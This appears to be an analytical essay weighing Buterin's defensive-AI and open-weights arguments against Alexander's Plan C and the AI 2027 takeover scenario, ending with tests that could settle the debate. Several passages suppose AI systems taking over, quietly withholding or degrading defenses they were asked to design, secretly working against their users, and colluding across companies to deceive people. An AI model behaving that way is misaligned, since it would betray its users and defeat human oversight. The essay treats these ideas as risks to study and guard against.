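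Buterin added that the scenario's AI has 100 million copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If they can't write secure code, he argued, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible in the scenario, but there the copies work for the attacker and have no reason to share the code they write.

To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wanted them to get information from many sources and to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone for rumors and dangerous links, is an early example. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyzer that is only slightly less intelligent. Such help looks more necessary now that an AI has beaten champion debaters. Buterin doubted that everyone would have a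 loyal AI by 2030 but thought that politicians, civil servants and some programmers could, and that this might be enough if everything important happens within one election cycle.

### The defenders' AI

Some critics answered that arguing about particular weapons misses the point, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can list. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a strong reason not to treat defenses against known methods as proof of safety. But an amateur can sometimes beat a grandmaster who starts without a queen, and Buterin wants to give people that kind of advantage. Neither side can say how large it would have to be.

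The critics' other objection, that AI would be designing the defenses, is harder to answer. In the scenario, AI designs nearly everything, including the air sensors, the immune treatments and the secure code. If one of these stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to deliver it or deliver a poor version. This also explains how the scenario can have a cure for cancer but no defense against plague, since an AI that wants people's trust has good reason to supply the cure. Buterin wrote that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in people's buildings. But in the scenario, the strongest AIs of the two rival countries have already joined forces.

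Buterin's argument therefore needs several strong AIs that don't cooperate against people. More companies would help only if their models fail independently. If five defensive AIs each had an independent 30% chance of secretly working against their users, the chance that all five did would be about 0.2%. But developers train their models in similar ways on similar data. If a flaw in the shared method caused the problem, the chance that all five worked against their users could be close to 30%. Defenders have at least begun to use AI from different makers, as Hugging Face did when it analyzed the OpenAI agents' attack with another developer's model.

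The remaining difficulty is deployment. Buterin agreed that many of his countermeasures looked unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but replied that the scenario doesn't assume today's world. His reply holds for factories but is less convincing for ventilation, because a defender needs the consent of millions of building owners, while Consensus-1 can build on an ice cap without asking anyone. Progress on vaccines and clean air has also been slow since July 2025.

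Kokotajlo's team hoped for a political agreement instead. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year account through 2040 of what the team thinks the United States should do. Alexander, who wrote some of it but isn't listed as a coauthor, called a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Buterin also wants a treaty, one that regulates the most advanced AI hardware. He differs from the team mainly in thinking that defenses could save many people without an agreement.

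According to *AI #194*, a November 2026 edition of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Buterin wrote in 2025 that his arguments get stronger as timelines get longer, so they are weaker on a timeline as short as Kokotajlo's.

### Quitting or staying ahead

Buterin concluded from *AI 2027* that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". If so, a well-meaning person who joins a leading laboratory to help it win may be making everyone less safe. This conclusion led directly to his next argument with Alexander.

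Alexander defended something close to that choice in *Against SURA*, in the autumn of 2026. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", holds that people who think their company is building something that could end the world should quit and warn everyone, and that companies and countries should stop even if their rivals continue. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with him but set out his reasoning fairly. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, like the team's road map. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which people survive come from the fallback, Plan C, in which the companies that take safety most seriously stay ahead. He thinks SURA damages this fallback because it takes careful people and careful companies out of the race.

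Whether he is right depends on how much the careful companies improve the odds. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and people have a 90% chance of surviving with one. Without a pause, their chance is 40% if careful companies lead and 20% if those companies have quit. Keeping the companies in the race then gives a 50% chance of survival, and SURA does better only if it raises the chance of a pause from 20% to more than about 43%. But if careful companies would raise survival without a pause only from 20% to 22%, because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, SURA needs to raise the chance of a pause only to about 22%.

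Mowshowitz's objection doesn't depend entirely on the odds. He thinks people need an extremely good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and that employees who quit and raise the alarm plainly have an effect.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could pause alone, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed, losing some of its lead but staying in the race. Irving also disputed that companies would more easily agree to pause on condition that others do, because this would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams.

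### A plan that anyone could adopt

Buterin (2026) replied on November 28 with *Contra Scott on SURA*, which relies heavily on Alexander's own earlier writing, perhaps because Buterin had admired him since his teens. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the "alignment-pilled" companies, those that take safety seriously, widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and use the time to make one AI as safe as they can. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

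EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) described Plan C as including a push for a worldwide halt. That would be much safer than the plan in Buterin's summary, in which rivals keep working during the pause, so the pause can last no longer than the lead over them.

Alexander had once distinguished between symmetric weapons such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good ones, and asymmetric weapons such as logical argument, which under good conditions favor whoever is right. Buterin classed Plan C as symmetric, because any company can say that it is the responsible one and must therefore go faster. He thought that in practice the plan amounted to the same thing as a crudely nationalistic post by an American tech entrepreneur. He also asked readers to consider that both sides in a typical conflict may have equally good reasons to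 believe they are right.

As EconoTimes reported, he argued that even if several laboratories sincerely cared about safety and followed the plan, they would race one another, and each might come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. He also doubted that anyone could make a powerful system safe under that pressure, or separate safety work from capabilities work.

Buterin is right that racing is a symmetric weapon, but unilateral stopping has a similar flaw. Appeals to conscience work best on conscientious people, so the most careful companies would lose their staff first.

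Alexander replied on X, and Pace (2026) quoted part of the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander wrote that his first choice was an agreement by everyone to pause, and his second was an agreement to pause among the safest companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but denied that the better side should then surrender. He compared this to war, which he thinks is evil, though he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

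In another of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. This captures a danger that Alexander's comparison leaves out, since a Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger everyone on Earth, while careful AI companies say that what they are building might. But Pace assumes a government that can stop both groups, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can.

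### Buterin's alternative

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists four things Buterin wants instead: public access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight that crosses borders. Public models and distributed defenses follow from his reply to *AI 2027*. If many countries and organizations have capable AI and their own protection, no single system can take everything by winning one fight. In 2025 he had called this armoring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. He added that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it good to advance frontier AI faster.

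For the checks, he suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no company or government could easily control the whole model. If computers in three countries each held a third of the weights, the model would have to pass intermediate results from country to country and back to produce each token. At perhaps 0.2 seconds per token, a 10,000-token answer would spend more than half an hour in transit. Researchers studying a dangerous model could accept that delay, but a company in a race would want to bring the weights together. Any of the three countries could also stop the model by disconnecting, much as any of the three bodies could under Buterin's earlier proposal for a pause in computing.

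A sandbox can't contain a model whose weights anyone may download, so somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Whoever decides will hold some of the central power that d/acc tries to avoid.

Buterin also raised a concern about fairness that Alexander's calculation of survival leaves out. He pointed out that AI companies' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. If a careful American company wins, the world might be safe, but people in other countries would depend on that company's goodwill. This concern also explains his sympathy for the Chinese laboratories that publish their models.

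### What a lag of six months is worth

Alexander called himself neutral on open weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks open models could determine whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He doubts that governments will tolerate them for long, but he would rather wait for the first serious disaster than spend political capital on a ban now.

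He argued that he can wait because the best open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. If companies make their own AIs safe and an open model turns out to be dangerous, the safe AIs will have about six months to warn people and prepare. He expects the balance to favor defenders even after that. The lag may be shrinking, at least for hacking, where AISI's estimate had fallen to four to seven months by July 2026.

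People who fear misuse see the same lag as a deadline. At their 2026 pace, the maintainers who receive Anthropic's bug reports would clear only about 13% of their backlog in six months. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *AI #197* about the cryptographic discoveries that the NSA announced in December. He wrote that AI's new abilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

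Buterin sees a short lag as mostly good, because it means that nobody is far ahead and that defenders everywhere can soon use nearly the best tools. But it is a problem for Plan C, because a pause can last only as long as the careful companies' lead over their closest rival, which may be another closed company less than six months behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likewise argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, and should therefore make the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and nobody gave a clear answer, so it is possible that no lead would ever be considered large enough to start a pause.

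A lag in months also doesn't reveal how much stronger the leader is. Buterin explained why in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AIs improve exponentially, the ratio between the leader and a follower stays the same. If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is six months ahead is always about 2.8 times as capable. But if growth itself speeds up, the ratio increases. One simple case is

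capability = 1 / (months left before a runaway point)

where capability becomes unlimited at the runaway point. A follower six months behind then compares with the leader like this:

| Months left for the leader | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 3 times |
| 1 | 7 times |

Real growth can't become infinite, but the table shows how a harmless lag can become decisive with little warning. Buterin's worst case was a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, after which a lead of a few weeks might be enough to take over.

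Alexander's plan to wait for a small disaster has a similar weakness. He argued that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack will kill few people and frighten governments into acting. He conceded that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt in between. If effectiveness doubles every four months, going from twice to about 1,000 times takes nine doublings, or three years. If serious attempts come once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in those three years is only about 45%. He expects AI to make attempts more common, and at two a year the chance would be above 99%. He also counts on a wave of hacking as a warning, which seems more likely to come before a bioterrorist attack.

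Even then, a ban would come late. Alexander himself wrote that anyone can download an open model and retrain it to hack. A government could stop companies from publishing the next model, but it couldn't recall the one that caused the disaster. A ban in one country also wouldn't apply to labs in others, including China, which by his account produces the best open models.

### What would change their conclusions

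Buterin's view depends on the second-best AI being good enough to defend people against the best one. AISI could test this in its simulated networks by having a six-month-old model defend against an attack by the newest one, and repeating the test with each generation. If the older model defended well in 2026 but could barely defend at all in 2028, a six-month lead would be becoming decisive, and distributing models six months late would no longer protect anyone. His view would also fail if models from different companies helped one another deceive their users in such tests.

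Alexander wrote that it would "shock" him if the supporters of open weights managed to avoid even a small disaster. The industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within about a year, so his prediction will soon be tested. If those models circulate for two years, defenders use them widely, and no attack is bad enough to prompt a ban, he should become much more optimistic about Buterin's approach.

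A key test of Plan C is whether careful companies can cooperate. If the leaders reached a danger point they had defined in advance and kept going because they distrusted one another, Plan C would have failed at the step Alexander already considers risky. If one company tried Irving's conditional pause and its rivals followed, stopping first would look like a way to get the bargain Alexander prefers. If the rivals sped up instead, Alexander's case against SURA would be stronger.
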